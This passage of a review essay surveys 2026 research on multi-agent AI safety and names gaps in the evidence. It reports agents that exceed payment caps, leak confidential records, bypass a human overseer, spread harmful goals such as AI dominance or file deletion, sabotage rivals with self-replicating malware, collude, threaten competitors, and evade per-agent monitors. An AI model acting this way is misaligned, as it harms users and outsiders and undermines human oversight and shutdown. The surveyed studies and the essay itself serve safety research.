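Consulting and programming teams share a product that someone could inspect, but in much office work each agent handles one step and moves on. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, studied this by building five simulated workplaces. They ran ten models from seven companies in each workplace and analysed 1,158 runs.

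In one workplace, five customer-service agents could each compensate a customer up to a limit, and the company capped the total one customer could receive. If the cap is $40 and three agents each pay $15, the total is $5 too high, even though each payment may be within the agent's own limit. The agents exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs. They could look up earlier payments, but under stronger pressure to perform they checked less often and paid out more.

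In another experiment, an agent passed a request to a specialist agent that had access to confidential records. In 70 of 90 runs, the person who made the request received information they had no right to see. The specialist could check what the person was allowed to see, but did not do so in any run. This resembles the combined failure that *Safety is Non-Compositional* had proved possible, and ordinary models produced it without any attacker.

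Agents also deferred to rank. When an intern wrongly blamed an outside supplier for an incident, the reviewing agent repeated the accusation in 1.7 per cent of runs. When the same claim came from a vice-president with power over the reviewer, the agent repeated it in 20 per cent. A follow-up with 48 runs suggested that power over the reviewer mattered more than the title, but it was too small to be conclusive.

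No model did best in every test. Kimi K2.6, for instance, broke the compensation cap in all six of its runs but did not falsely blame the supplier in any of 12 runs. A company therefore can't avoid these failures just by buying the safest model.

The percentages are poor estimates of what happens in real offices, because Ma and colleagues designed each workplace so that a particular failure could occur and they could observe it. Their main comparisons are also between teams under different conditions, so these comparisons can't show how many of the same mistakes a single agent would make if it handled the whole case.

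The repairs are perhaps the most useful part. Ma and colleagues changed the software around the models rather than the models themselves, for example by passing a person's permissions along with their request. In 100 new runs, the targeted failures occurred only three times. However, the team tested the repairs with a single model, and an AI auditor still reported other problems in 30 of the runs.

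That auditor is also relevant to the joint call's question of how to trace a group's failure to its source. Given 100 records, 44 of which contained a known failure, the auditor found all 44. It also reported problems in 33 of the other 56, some of which may have been real. When it had to support its findings in a fixed format, 80 of 81 findings pointed to identifiable steps in the record, compared with 42 of 87 when it could write freely.

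However, the auditor had the record of the whole workflow. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues in which monitors that read each agent's record separately failed to stop attackers who split a harmful task among several agents. When the agents have different owners, there may be only separate records.

### Two agents that stop asking permission

Overseers who discover a problem need to be able to stop the agents. Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. One theory is that an agent unsure whether its plan is good has a reason to ask someone who knows, because that person will usually approve a good plan and stop a bad one.

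Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, proved that agents that would each ask permission when alone may not do so when there are two of them. In their example, a firm is considering two advertising campaigns, each controlled by a different agent. Each agent can launch its campaign without asking, ask the marketing manager for permission, or scrap the campaign. The manager knows what each campaign is worth but sometimes chooses badly. Given a choice between a campaign worth 1 and no campaign, the manager chooses the campaign about 73 per cent of the time.

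Each agent is very uncertain about both campaigns, but on average expects its own to be worth 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, so the result is 40 per cent of the first campaign's value plus 60 per cent of the second's. The table gives agent 1's expected value for each combination, followed by agent 2's.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 asks | Agent 2 scraps |
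|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 asks** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 scraps** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 has scrapped its campaign, agent 1 expects 0.49 from asking and 0.48 from launching, so it asks. Agent 2 would also ask if agent 1 had scrapped its campaign. If both plan to ask, agent 1 can do slightly better by launching (0.41 instead of 0.39), because if it asks, the manager might run only agent 2's campaign, which agent 1 expects to lose money. Once agent 1 launches, agent 2 expects 0.10 from launching and only 0.03 from asking, so it launches too. Agent 1 then has no reason to go back to asking, which would give it −0.18 instead of −0.10. Both agents bypass the manager, although each expected a much better result if both had asked.

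The paper's formulas allow a wider range than the 0.01 margin its chosen numbers produce. A lone agent asks permission as long as it expects its campaign to be worth no more than 0.5, but two agents can get stuck launching without permission once each expects more than 0.3 from its own campaign and an equally large loss from the other's.

The trouble comes from the shared budget. Agrawal and colleagues prove that if the campaigns' values simply added up, any number of agents that each ask when alone would also ask together. But small departures from simple addition can change this result. Suppose one of two agents expects 0.4 from its campaign, and running both campaigns brings an extra 0.15. If the other agent launches, the first agent's campaign adds 0.55, which is above the limit of 0.5, so the first agent launches without asking.

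In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues illustrated the idea with two countries whose AI systems detect the same cyber threat. If both systems wait for human approval, each country gets a payoff of 6. If both act at once, each gets 3. If only one waits, its country gets 2 and the other gets 4. Each system should therefore do whatever it expects the other to do. As in the Stag Hunt, they can reach the good outcome if they trust each other.

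In the formal model, the agents choose at the same time, can't communicate, and all answer to one person. Communication might let them agree to ask, while having different owners would probably make the problem worse. It is also unclear whether agents built on language models weigh their options this way. Even so, the proof is a good reason to test shutdown on groups, as Critch and Krueger wanted in 2020, rather than rely on each agent having passed alone.

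### How far a harmful idea travels

During the attack on Hugging Face, agents passed on working methods. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents can also pass on goals. They define a mind virus as an idea that leads the agents that adopt it to spread it further. They produced such ideas by having a language model rewrite candidate messages over many rounds and keeping those that spread best.

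In the first experiment, six agents worked on a shared programming project. One of them carried the idea and could only send messages to the others. A language model then checked the notes each agent had left for itself. Harmless ideas, such as a love of whales, generally spread better than harmful ones. The belief that AI should dominate people took hold among agents built on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those built on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Truly harmful actions were rare even among the converts, although Gemini agents quite often discussed how to convert or isolate teammates that hadn't joined. When the carrier could reach only one agent, which then had to persuade the rest, the idea usually spread no further.

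The second experiment imitated a large, loose network. Agents met in pairs and, after each meeting, forgot everything except what they had saved in files. If an agent carrying an idea passes it on in a fraction *p* of its meetings, the idea spreads through the network when each carrier meets more than 1/*p* others. For messages that told agents to do something, such as install a program, *p* was 55 per cent when the carrier had saved the message in the file that serves as its standing instructions, and 17 per cent when the message was in another file. Such messages therefore need about two meetings per carrier to spread in the first case and about six in the second. Developers could make them much less infectious by preventing agents from editing their own standing instructions.

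Beliefs also changed as agents retold them. In one chain, a message about the rights of AI systems became a vaguer call for agents to take one another seriously. Hammond and colleagues had found a similar loss when a model repeatedly rewrote news articles. Although the loss was a fault in the news articles, it offers some protection here, because a harmful belief may become harmless before it spreads far. Some messages avoided this loss by including an instruction to copy the text word for word.

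Models that resisted one kind of message didn't always resist another. Claude Haiku 4.5 never passed on a harmful ideology in these chains, but it passed on an instruction to delete a user's files when the message presented this as tidying up. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to such instructions as Haiku, a smaller model, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune.

Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions made the agent almost completely immune to them. The warning still worked when Papadopoulos and colleagues developed new messages specifically to defeat it. Some warned agents even persuaded agents that already carried the idea to remove it from their files.

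The warning could protect a network even if many owners ignored it. Suppose each carrier meets four agents at random and passes the idea to 55 per cent of those without a warning. If no agents have the warning, each carrier produces 2.2 new carriers on average. If 55 per cent of agents have it, this falls to 0.99 and the idea slowly dies out.

Mind viruses also spread poorly on social media. In a local imitation of Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, the same method produced none that spread by posts alone, partly because agents trusted posts less than direct messages. The researchers found several attempts to spread mind viruses on the real Moltbook, but none was very successful.

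An attacker could probably do worse than these results show, because the researchers used a fairly simple method and developed their messages mainly on two models. But most of their agents had little else to do, and those with other tasks often failed to pass the message on. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the danger is real but limited at present, which seems fair.

### Influence without a readable message

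A warning helps only if an agent can recognise what it should resist. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) looked for influence that has no recognisable content. Language models associate unrelated things in odd ways. For example, when the researchers told one small model to favour the number 613, it became more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal.

The researchers gave an instruction of this kind to the first of six agents and let the agents talk in a chain, each only with its neighbours. Afterwards, the other agents also named the lion more often than usual, although no message in the analysed conversations mentioned lions. The effect weakened with each step along the chain but did not disappear. In a second test, the same method could make agents further along the chain less accurate on questions about common misconceptions.

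This is a small-scale version of the hidden channel that Schroeder de Witt worried about, and a filter for harmful content would have nothing to remove. But the effect may be weaker than it sounds. Conversations about randomly chosen numbers also made agents name the lion more often, so some of the increase came from the conversation itself. The researchers tested only two small open models, and every agent in a group ran on the same one. The associations differ between models, so the influence would probably fade faster in a mixed group, which would be another advantage of not running every agent on the same model.

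### Agents with opposed goals

Unlike most of the agents discussed so far, those in an Anthropic experiment that Anderson describes had a reason to fight. The company put Claude agents to work on the same codebase with slightly different instructions, telling some to convert it to one programming language and others to convert it to another. The agents tried to stop one another and shut one another down, and often went to extremes. Some sabotaged their rivals with increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware.

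Clifton's theory explains why rational parties may fight when they have secrets or can't trust each other's promises, but a person with this job would have avoided this conflict by asking which language the owner wanted. A company can easily issue contradictory instructions like these by accident when several employees direct agents in the same system, so the experiment matters even for companies that never let their agents interact with outsiders' agents.

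Competition can also bring out behaviour that comes from training done for other purposes. In Vending-Bench Arena, AI models run rival vending-machine businesses. Anderson reports that Claude models threatened competitors and refused to pay refunds, in addition to the lies and cartels mentioned earlier. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training for business tasks and training to withstand hostile agents. It left both out when it trained Claude Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared. That supports Anthropic's explanation, though successive models usually differ in other ways too. It also suggests that a developer can correct such behaviour once it knows about it, though the resulting agent may be easier for others to exploit.

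Anthropic also tested whether a group of agents can do things its members can't do alone. With the same amount of computing, a coordinated group found about as many security flaws in a body of code as independent agents that each searched their own section. This doesn't fit easily with the patchwork hypothesis of Tomašev and colleagues, in which agents become more capable by working together.

The teams in the study by Shen and colleagues scored higher on business goals, but this is weak evidence that they were more capable. In the software tasks, a program that treats fewer patients automatically saves money, so a team can score higher by giving less weight to the other goal. The search for flaws isn't decisive either, because it divides easily into separate parts. Anderson points out that a real attacker gains more from coordination, for example by acting in many places before the defenders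 can respond.

### Small teams, few runs and identical models

The groups in these experiments had between two and 16 agents, whereas about 1,200 used the message board during the Hugging Face attack. A problem can appear suddenly as a group grows, as it does in the retry storm, so a small experiment may miss it. The studies of teams do not show whether diffusion of responsibility gets worse with 100 members, levels off, or is replaced by another problem.

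Most runs were also short. The programming agents in the study of mind viruses had 30 turns each, while some of the OpenAI agents worked for days. Slow changes, such as owners replacing honest agents with more profitable ones, can't appear in an experiment that ends when the agents finish the program.

Srinivasan and colleagues typically ran each combination of model and team about 30 times. That is enough runs to detect a 59-point gap, but far too few to rule out a failure that occurs in one run in 100. A company that runs 1,000 such teams a day would see about ten of these failures daily.

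The evidence that teams take less care than single agents comes almost entirely from tests of Claude. Shen and colleagues also tested two GPT models and found no clear gap, but this is weak evidence that those models don't have one. Single agents built on GPT-4.1 already had low ethics scores, so a team's score had less room to fall, and GPT-5-Mini had trouble sending emails in the right format. The study would have to be repeated with stronger models from several developers to show whether the gap is common to teams in general.

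In the comparisons with single agents, every member of a team ran on the same model, so they all had the same tendencies and weaknesses. A team that mixes models might catch more errors, because one model may detect what another misses. Its members might also misunderstand each other more often, as the two drivers did in the ambulance experiment.

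## Questions the agendas share, and those still unstudied

The 2026 experiments have begun to answer some of the agendas' questions but barely addressed others. The table compares nine of the calls. A filled circle marks a question that a call covers as a subject in its own right, an open circle one that it touches on, and a dash one that is not among its themes.

| Question | Manheim (2018) | Critch and Krueger (2020) | Clifton (2020) | Dafoe and colleagues (2020) | Hammond and colleagues (2025) | Schroeder de Witt (2025) | Tomašev and colleagues (2025) | Joint call (2026) | Reid and colleagues (2026) | State of study |
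|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agents as a group | – | – | – | – | ● | ○ | ○ | ● | ● | Partly answered |
| Collusion | ○ | ○ | – | ○ | ● | ● | ○ | ● | ● | Partly answered |
| How failures spread | – | – | – | – | ● | ● | ○ | ● | ● | Partly answered |
| Halting failures across platforms | – | ○ | – | – | ○ | ○ | ● | ○ | ● | No study found |
| Collective agency | – | ○ | – | – | ● | – | ● | ● | ○ | Toy settings only |
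| Commitment and threats in bargaining | – | ○ | ● | ● | ● | ○ | ○ | ● | ○ | Toy settings only |
| Identity and reputation | – | – | – | ○ | ● | ○ | ● | ● | ● | Partly answered |
| Tracing harm to its source | – | – | – | – | ● | ● | ○ | ● | ● | Partly answered |
| Stability of large populations | ● | ○ | – | – | ● | ○ | ● | ● | ● | Toy settings only |
| Effects on people outside the system | – | ● | – | ○ | ● | ● | ○ | – | ○ | Toy settings only |

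A question counted as "partly answered" may still be mostly open. For example, payment companies can identify agents inside their own networks, and an AI auditor can trace a failure when it has the whole record, but neither method works on the open web between parties that don't know each other.

The last column is based on the studies already described and on a search of preprints up to November 2026 about predicting group behaviour, the spread of errors and collective agency. The search didn't cover ways to halt failures across platforms, so that entry relies on the August review by Reid and colleagues. Companies may also have done unpublished work.

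### What lasted, what faded and what is new

Instability is the oldest question in the table. Manheim described in 2018 how sensible actions can combine to cause a collapse, and the joint call still includes questions about sudden changes in groups. Commitment and the problem of shutting down many agents at once have appeared in agendas since 2020. These questions have lasted partly because there was little evidence. As late as 2025, Hammond and colleagues found that most work on unstable dynamics used small, abstract games and simple learning programs.

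The joint call leaves out several other early questions. Critch and Krueger wanted criteria for inspecting laboratories and a secure place for people in an economy of machines, but the call covers neither. It also doesn't mention surrogate goals or military conflict, although Hammond and colleagues still covered military uses in 2025. The call omits these topics partly because it funds technical work on agents that share digital infrastructure, but it still covers the concerns of 2020 less than it covers fraud.

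How to test agents, identify them and trace harm to them became prominent questions once such agents existed. Another new question is whether people will be able to read what agents write to one another. Reid and colleagues leave open whether every message must stay readable or whether agents could just attach a readable explanation. The second option is less demanding, but the explanation may not match the agent's actual reasoning.

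The calls also differ in their main concern. Clifton worried most about conflict between very powerful systems, Schroeder de Witt worries most about attackers and hidden coordination, and Tomašev and colleagues worry most about a market without rules. Reid and colleagues start from the case of a company that wants to deploy an agent soon.

These starting points lead to different studies of the same problem. Suppose ten suppliers' agents stop undercutting one another. A study modeled on the work of Tomašev and colleagues would test which fees or rules bring prices down again. A security researcher would search the agents' messages for a hidden signal, and an adviser to the buyer would ask who holds the records and who can expel a supplier. Someone with Clifton's concerns would ask what the agents threaten to do to a supplier that cuts its price. All four could use the same simulated market,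 which is a good reason for the joint call to emphasize testbeds.

### How far the safety benchmarks reach

A benchmark is a standard test that lets researchers compare models. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* catalogues 40 benchmarks of agents' behaviour published between April 2023 and March 2026. Nine of them deal mainly with risks from groups of agents, the most for any of the ten kinds of risk in the review.

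The nine tests are very similar. All run in closed, artificial environments and give agents a limited set of tools. None covers failures that cascade between agents, or coordination over long periods, in systems that people actually use. Six of the nine also measure only safety, not whether the agents did their job, so a group that refuses every request, or is too incompetent to do any harm, can get an excellent score.

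The nine benchmarks have still produced useful results. AgentLeak, which tests privacy in 1,000 scenarios, found that auditors who read only a system's final outputs would miss 41.7 per cent of violations, because agents also leak data in their messages to one another. In SafeAgents, attacks on one set of coding tasks succeeded 62.5 per cent of the time against a single agent and 83.7 per cent against a centrally managed team. ColludeBench includes a simulated market and measures consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay. When the agents colluded, the surplus fell from 79.3 to zero. This is evidence about harm to outsiders, though only simulated ones.

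Tests of single agents are a poor substitute for tests of groups. The reviewers ranked 12 models by safety on each of four benchmarks, none of which was mainly about groups. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), which is no better than chance. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model when users asked for harmful tasks and the safest when attackers hid instructions in the agent's data. GPT-5.4 was among the safest when users asked for harmful tasks and among the least safe against hidden instructions. The benchmarks measure different risks, so their rankings needn't agree. But if results on one single-agent test predict so little about results on another, they probably predict little about how that agent behaves in a group.

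Since March, researchers have started to fill the gap on cascading failures. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) followed false claims along chains of two to seven agents and recorded whether later agents corrected, weakened, preserved or amplified them. *OrchestraBench* (2026) tests how far an error spreads when several specialised agents share a task. Such errors are easy to miss because a request sent to the wrong agent can still get a plausible answer.

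*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) goes further and predicts how errors will spread. It measures how each agent responds to an error and combines these measurements according to how the agents are connected. In the simplest case, if each of three agents in a row passes on half the errors it receives, one error in eight gets through. The method measures only how strongly errors spread in one system relative to another, so a company could use it to choose between two designs but not to predict how many errors to expect.

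### Sudden shifts as a population grows

Some groups of agents behave differently once they pass a certain size, and nobody can yet predict that size for agents that do real work. The best predictions so far are for agents trying to agree on one of two options.

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) builds on a result by De Marzo, Castellano and García. Let one option's lead, *m*, be the share of agents that favour it minus the share that favour the other. An agent that sees its peers' choices picks that option with probability ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1], where β measures how strongly agents follow the majority. If every agent then chooses again, the new lead is tanh(β*m*) on average, or roughly β*m* when the lead is small. A small lead therefore tends to grow when β is above 1, and most of the group ends up agreeing. When β is below 1, the lead tends to shrink and the group stays split. For example,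 a lead of 10 percentage points grows to about 12 and then 14 with β at 1.2, but shrinks to about 8 and then 6 with β at 0.8.

For some models, β falls as the group grows. For Llama-3-70B, an older open model, it reaches 1 at a critical size of about 50 agents. For more capable models, De Marzo and colleagues could establish only that the critical size is at least about 1,000. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* attributes the limit to how well an agent can perceive the balance of opinion in a large group.

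Language models suit this kind of research because a researcher can show the same agent every possible mix of opinions and record its answers. But *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that real agents often see only their immediate surroundings, such as posts by accounts they follow, rather than a tally of the whole population. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) linked each agent to four others and tested whether predictions carry over between populations of 16 to 128 agents. The agents updated their opinions only three times, and the test reused questions from the calibration stage.

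Extrapolating from small groups of agents to larger ones is risky. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026), which used 50 to 150 agents, the effect of group size depended on the models' temperature, which controls how random their choices are. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) had three models play games about shared resources. Gemini's strategies for one game worked in small groups but failed catastrophically in large ones.

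Studies of human crowds may not help much either. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) compared people and language models in a game where each player submits a number and adjusts it after feedback on the group. The share of people who never changed their number rose from 4 per cent in small groups to 19 per cent in large ones. None of the language model players kept the same number throughout. Players who don't change their number can steady a group while others adjust, so a large group of agents may swing back and forth where a large group of people would settle.

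A good study would measure single agents with tools and memory, publish a predicted critical group size, and only then test groups smaller and larger than that size. It should also count false alarms, because an operator who expects a collapse at every size will never add another agent.

Cost is one reason nobody seems to have done this. Running groups of 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 agents 30 times each takes 59,520 agent runs. At $5 a run, that is about $298,000, nearly all of the joint call's $300,000 limit for exploratory work. Memory is a harder problem. An agent that remembers earlier rounds may come to follow the majority more or less strongly, so a value of β measured at the start may soon be wrong.

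### A usable measure of collective agency

A group can achieve more than its members without having a goal of its own. *Superminds Test* (2026) uses a simple definition of collective intelligence, under which the group must do better than any member does alone. This tests the group's ability, but can't show what the group is trying to achieve, if anything.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose a measure of goals that counts a group as a collective agent if treating it as one rational agent with a goal correctly predicts what it does, including after someone intervenes. Their first example is a common design for learning programs, in which an "actor" learns to choose actions that a "critic" rates highly, while the critic learns to predict the reward accurately. Neither part has the goal of obtaining reward, but together they behave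 like one agent that does.

The definition needs a safeguard, because any behaviour is consistent with an agent that doesn't care what happens. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore look for groups whose strategy changes when their circumstances change. They also prove that, under certain conditions, members whose strategies don't respond to anything else in the system can't form a group agent of this kind. This result could help rule out collusion, for example between two models that are supposed to check each other.

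To show how the measure works, the researchers simulated 1,000 citizens in five countries. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's benefit is *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*², where *q* is the country's own pollution, *Q* is the world total, and *a*, *b* and *d* differ from person to person. The researchers changed some citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with a benefit of the same form. They compared the errors with those from assuming that nothing would change.

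| How a country decides | Error when each country is treated as one agent | Error when assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| Payments that make honest voting worthwhile | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One random citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

By this measure, a country that follows its median voter behaves much like a single agent, and a country ruled by a random citizen doesn't. This result is encouraging because it fits common sense. But the researchers used 1,000 sets of changes to train the model and 500 to test it. That is easy with simulated voters, but 1,500 experiments on a group of 100 language-model agents would take 150,000 agent runs. Schmidt Sciences cites an earlier version of this work among the proposals it considers hard to use in practice, and Jørgensen and colleagues leave language-model agents to future research.

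The attack on Hugging Face shows why a measure is needed. *The Hermon Moment* (2026) interprets the agents' message board as a weak collective agent, less unified than a company but more unified than a crowd. The best evidence is that some agents weighed the value of their own run against the value of information for the group, and gave the group's benefit as a reason to go ahead. But training had encouraged these agents to collaborate, so each may simply have been inclined to help.

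A good study would change something that matters to the individual agents but not to the group's supposed goal. Suppose 100 agents share a message board and an impossible test, and researchers convince 50 of them that they have already passed. If those 50 stop work, their own goals explain their earlier work. If they keep trying to outwit the grader, a group goal becomes more plausible. The researchers would also need to pair some agents that believe they have passed with one colleague that still needs help. If these agents help just as much, ordinary helpfulness is the simpler explanation.

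### Populations that run for months

Several agendas discuss the risk of slow changes in populations of agents, as owners replace some agents and the rest adapt. Nobody knows how quickly this happens among agents from different developers, or whether it tends to make them safer or more dangerous.

The AI Village comes closest to a long-running population. According to Reid and colleagues, its agents have shared an environment for more than a year. The agents built a public page where outside agents can contact them, revised its rules after awkward encounters, and listed themselves in directories of agents. But the Village has run only once, so researchers can't tell whether its agents would have settled on the same rules if they had started again from the same point.

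*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* simulates many generations, with successful strategies becoming more common. But its agents had fixed strategies and chose between two actions, so they couldn't invent new responses to rivals. This matters because adaptation can undermine rules that seem sound in theory. In a second-price auction, for example, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to the bidder. Hammond and colleagues cite research in which automated bidders that kept adjusting to one another never settled on such bids.

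A better experiment would run 20 populations for three months, identical except that ten would have agents from one developer and ten would have agents from five. Researchers would track prices, broken agreements, harm to outsiders, and how quickly owners replace unsuccessful agents, which determines the strength of selection. If all ten mixed populations drifted the same way, regulators could plan for it, but if they ended up far apart, even a good test of one population would be little help in predicting another.

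Rival companies would have to supply agents and leave them unchanged for three months, and they have commercial reasons to refuse both. The result would also soon be out of date, because agents outside the experiment would keep changing.

### Halting a failure across platforms

The steps for halting a failure on one platform are familiar. Nobody knows how well they would work when a failure spreads across several platforms and some operators act late or not at all.

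Suppose 100 agents have installed the malicious tool from the earlier example, which three directories list. The number grows by 60 per cent an hour, and each directory accounts for a third of the growth. After 12 hours, about 28,000 agents have the tool. If one directory removes it at the start, growth falls to 40 per cent an hour and the total is about 5,700. If two remove it, the total is about 890. Partial action helps, but the number still grows about ninefold in 12 hours if even one directory does nothing.

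The real rates are missing from this calculation. A good study would be a drill in which several operators run copies of their platforms, a harmless tool spreads among test agents, and nobody knows in advance when it will start. Researchers would measure how long each operator takes to notice, confirm and act, how many agents the tool reaches in the meantime, and how much legitimate work the halt interrupts. Some alarms should be false, because operators will look better prepared than they are if they never face the consequences of a mistaken halt.

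The drill should also include the restart, because agents can resume what they were doing, as OpenAI's agents did in July. A halt may achieve little if the agents restart with the same task and the same reasons to misbehave. The most difficult case is *rogue replication*, in which agents copy themselves and obtain their own computing power. Reid and colleagues see no party that could enforce a shutdown once such a population is running on the open web.

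This research needs legal help and the cooperation of rival operators at least as much as it needs better models. Operators that take part may reveal how slowly they react, and nobody has settled who pays when a halt on a live platform turns out to be a mistake. A drill on copies of the platforms would avoid most of the legal risk, so it seems a sensible place to begin.

### Bargaining when threats are possible

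There is a large body of theory on Clifton's question about commitment, but hardly any evidence from realistic agents. Anthropic's book market showed that agents can haggle for their owners, but the stakes were low. Hammond and colleagues cite a simple negotiation game in which repeated play and self-criticism made language models more aggressive bargainers. They also report that no one had yet found a practical use for having agents read each other's code to establish trust.

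In the earlier example of two agents that can each commit to demanding 60 out of 100, theory predicts that rational agents make incompatible demands 4 per cent of the time. Language models might do so far more often if similar models all decide to commit first, or almost never if they have learned from human text that an even split is fair.

Researchers could test how commitments affect bargaining between AI agents by having them negotiate a realistic contract and varying what they can commit to. One group could make no binding promises, a second could bind itself only if the other side did the same, and a third could also make unconditional demands. The study would record how many deals the agents reach, how many threats they make and carry out, and how much the failures harm everyone else. Some agents should face copies of themselves and others should face rival developers' models, because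 a strategy that works between copies may fail against a different model.

Toy games are inexpensive to run, but a realistic threat must put something of value at risk, which makes the experiment more expensive and harder to contain. The results could also help blackmailers, which is a reason to start with conditional promises and to keep the third group's agents in a sealed environment.

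## Who does this research, and what keeps others from it

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, sorted into 11 categories. None of the 80 was mainly about multi-agent safety, while 31 were about making better use of human feedback in training and 19 were about interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model. When Google DeepMind announced the joint call, it said it had focused for a decade on making individual models more capable, helpful and safe.

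### What the counts miss

The count of zero slightly understates the companies' work in this area. Delaney and colleagues gave each paper a single category and counted it only if a company had published it on its website or employed its first author. They searched for other papers by looking for safety terms in the title. This left out Melting Pot, a set of tests from Google DeepMind that measures how agents cooperate in groups. Google DeepMind also had a team for game theory and multi-agent research, although it didn't describe its work as safety. The count also excludes any research the companies didn't publish.

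In a larger count from 2026, researchers had a language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three large machine-learning conferences. The model classed 2,328 papers as AI safety and assigned each of them to one of 17 subjects. It assigned 45 of the safety papers, or 1.9 per cent, to multi-agent safety.

| Subject | Papers | Share of safety papers |
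|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 12.8% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7.0% |
| Tests of dangerous capabilities | 55 | 2.4% |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 1.9% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1.5% |
| Control of untrusted models | 9 | 0.4% |

The subject is small, but several others are smaller, including scheming and deception. The count also leaves out preprints, workshop papers and reports, so it misses some work like that covered here, including the 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues. It includes nothing from NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. Each paper gets only one subject, so a paper on agents that collude to fool a monitor might count as oversight. Older work on cooperation between learning programs may not count as safety at all.

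The difference between the two counts could be due to chance. At a rate of 1.9 per cent, a set of 80 company papers would include one or two on multi-agent safety on average, and none about a fifth of the time. The 2024 review is therefore good evidence that the companies published little on the subject, but weak evidence that they neglected it more than other researchers did.

### Why companies had little reason to look

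Delaney and colleagues also asked what a company would gain from each kind of research. They considered the company's reputation, the regulations it might have to follow, and whether the research would make its products more useful.

Concern for reputation gives companies little reason to study groups of agents. People know whom to blame when one company's model causes harm, but when the harm comes from an interaction between three companies' agents, each company can blame the other two. A company that prevents such harm may also get no credit for it. Regulation gives companies little reason too, because it is hard to write a rule when nobody can say who was responsible. Demand for useful products does give them a reason, since customers want agents that deal well with other agents.

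Delaney and colleagues concluded that multi-agent safety was one of three areas likely to progress slowly without help from governments, universities or philanthropists. They expected companies to become more interested in it as they built more agents, but thought assigning blame might remain a problem.

This has held up fairly well. Anthropic has since published its experiments with trading agents, conflicting instructions and coordinated searches for security flaws. OpenAI's best-known contribution is its account of the attack on Hugging Face, where there was no doubt whose agents were responsible. In both cases, the company was mostly studying agents it controlled, as the argument about blame would predict. Google DeepMind is a partial exception, because its papers on agent markets cover agents with many owners. But these papers are proposals, which cost much less than experiments and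 don't require a rival's cooperation.

### How experts rank the danger

Perhaps there is little research because the risk is small. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what experts think. It is a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then revise their ratings. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over the next five years, in three rounds. Harm counted as catastrophic if it meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

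Experts considered five of the 24 risks most severe: dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Multi-agent risks were not among them. The experts also estimated the chance of catastrophe from each risk if governments and companies took sensible, affordable precautions. Even then, the average estimate was above 10 per cent for five risks and between 5 and 10 per cent for the rest, including multi-agent risks.

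One expert argued that multi-agent systems are mostly "a catalyst of other risks". In this expert's view, better transparency would deal with agents that invent their own languages, and proper controls on each system would deal with agents that coordinate cyberattacks. Other experts disagreed. One worried less about the first superhuman system suddenly breaking away than about many systems coordinating faster than people could intervene. Another compared releasing millions of agents to releasing an invasive species, and feared that people would come to depend on the agents too much to switch them off.

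The catalyst view fits the Hugging Face attack, a cyberattack that coordination made much worse, but not the retry storm, where there was no smaller harm to amplify. Even when the view is right, controls designed for one agent may not be enough. If a safeguard stops each agent from breaking out of a test 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one of 1,200 independent agents gets out is about 70 per cent, and that agent may tell the others how it did it.

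If interaction between agents mainly makes other risks worse, the survey probably understates its importance. An expert who thinks coordination will make cyberattacks more damaging can count the extra damage under cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap. The experts also gave their ratings more than half a year before the Hugging Face attack, and may rate the risk differently now.

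The survey has other limits as a guide to spending. The participants were specialists in AI risk, who may be more worried than other experts, and they were not chosen for their record as forecasters. They rated the severity of only those risks they said they knew about. Of the 272 participants, 109 claimed expertise in multi-agent risks and 84 in weapons and cyberattacks. So a lack of people who consider themselves qualified doesn't seem to explain the small number of papers on multi-agent risks, although many of these people may work on policy rather than experiments. Saeri and colleagues also didn't ask how far research would reduce each risk, which a funder needs to know as well as the risk's severity.

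### Who pays, and who does the work

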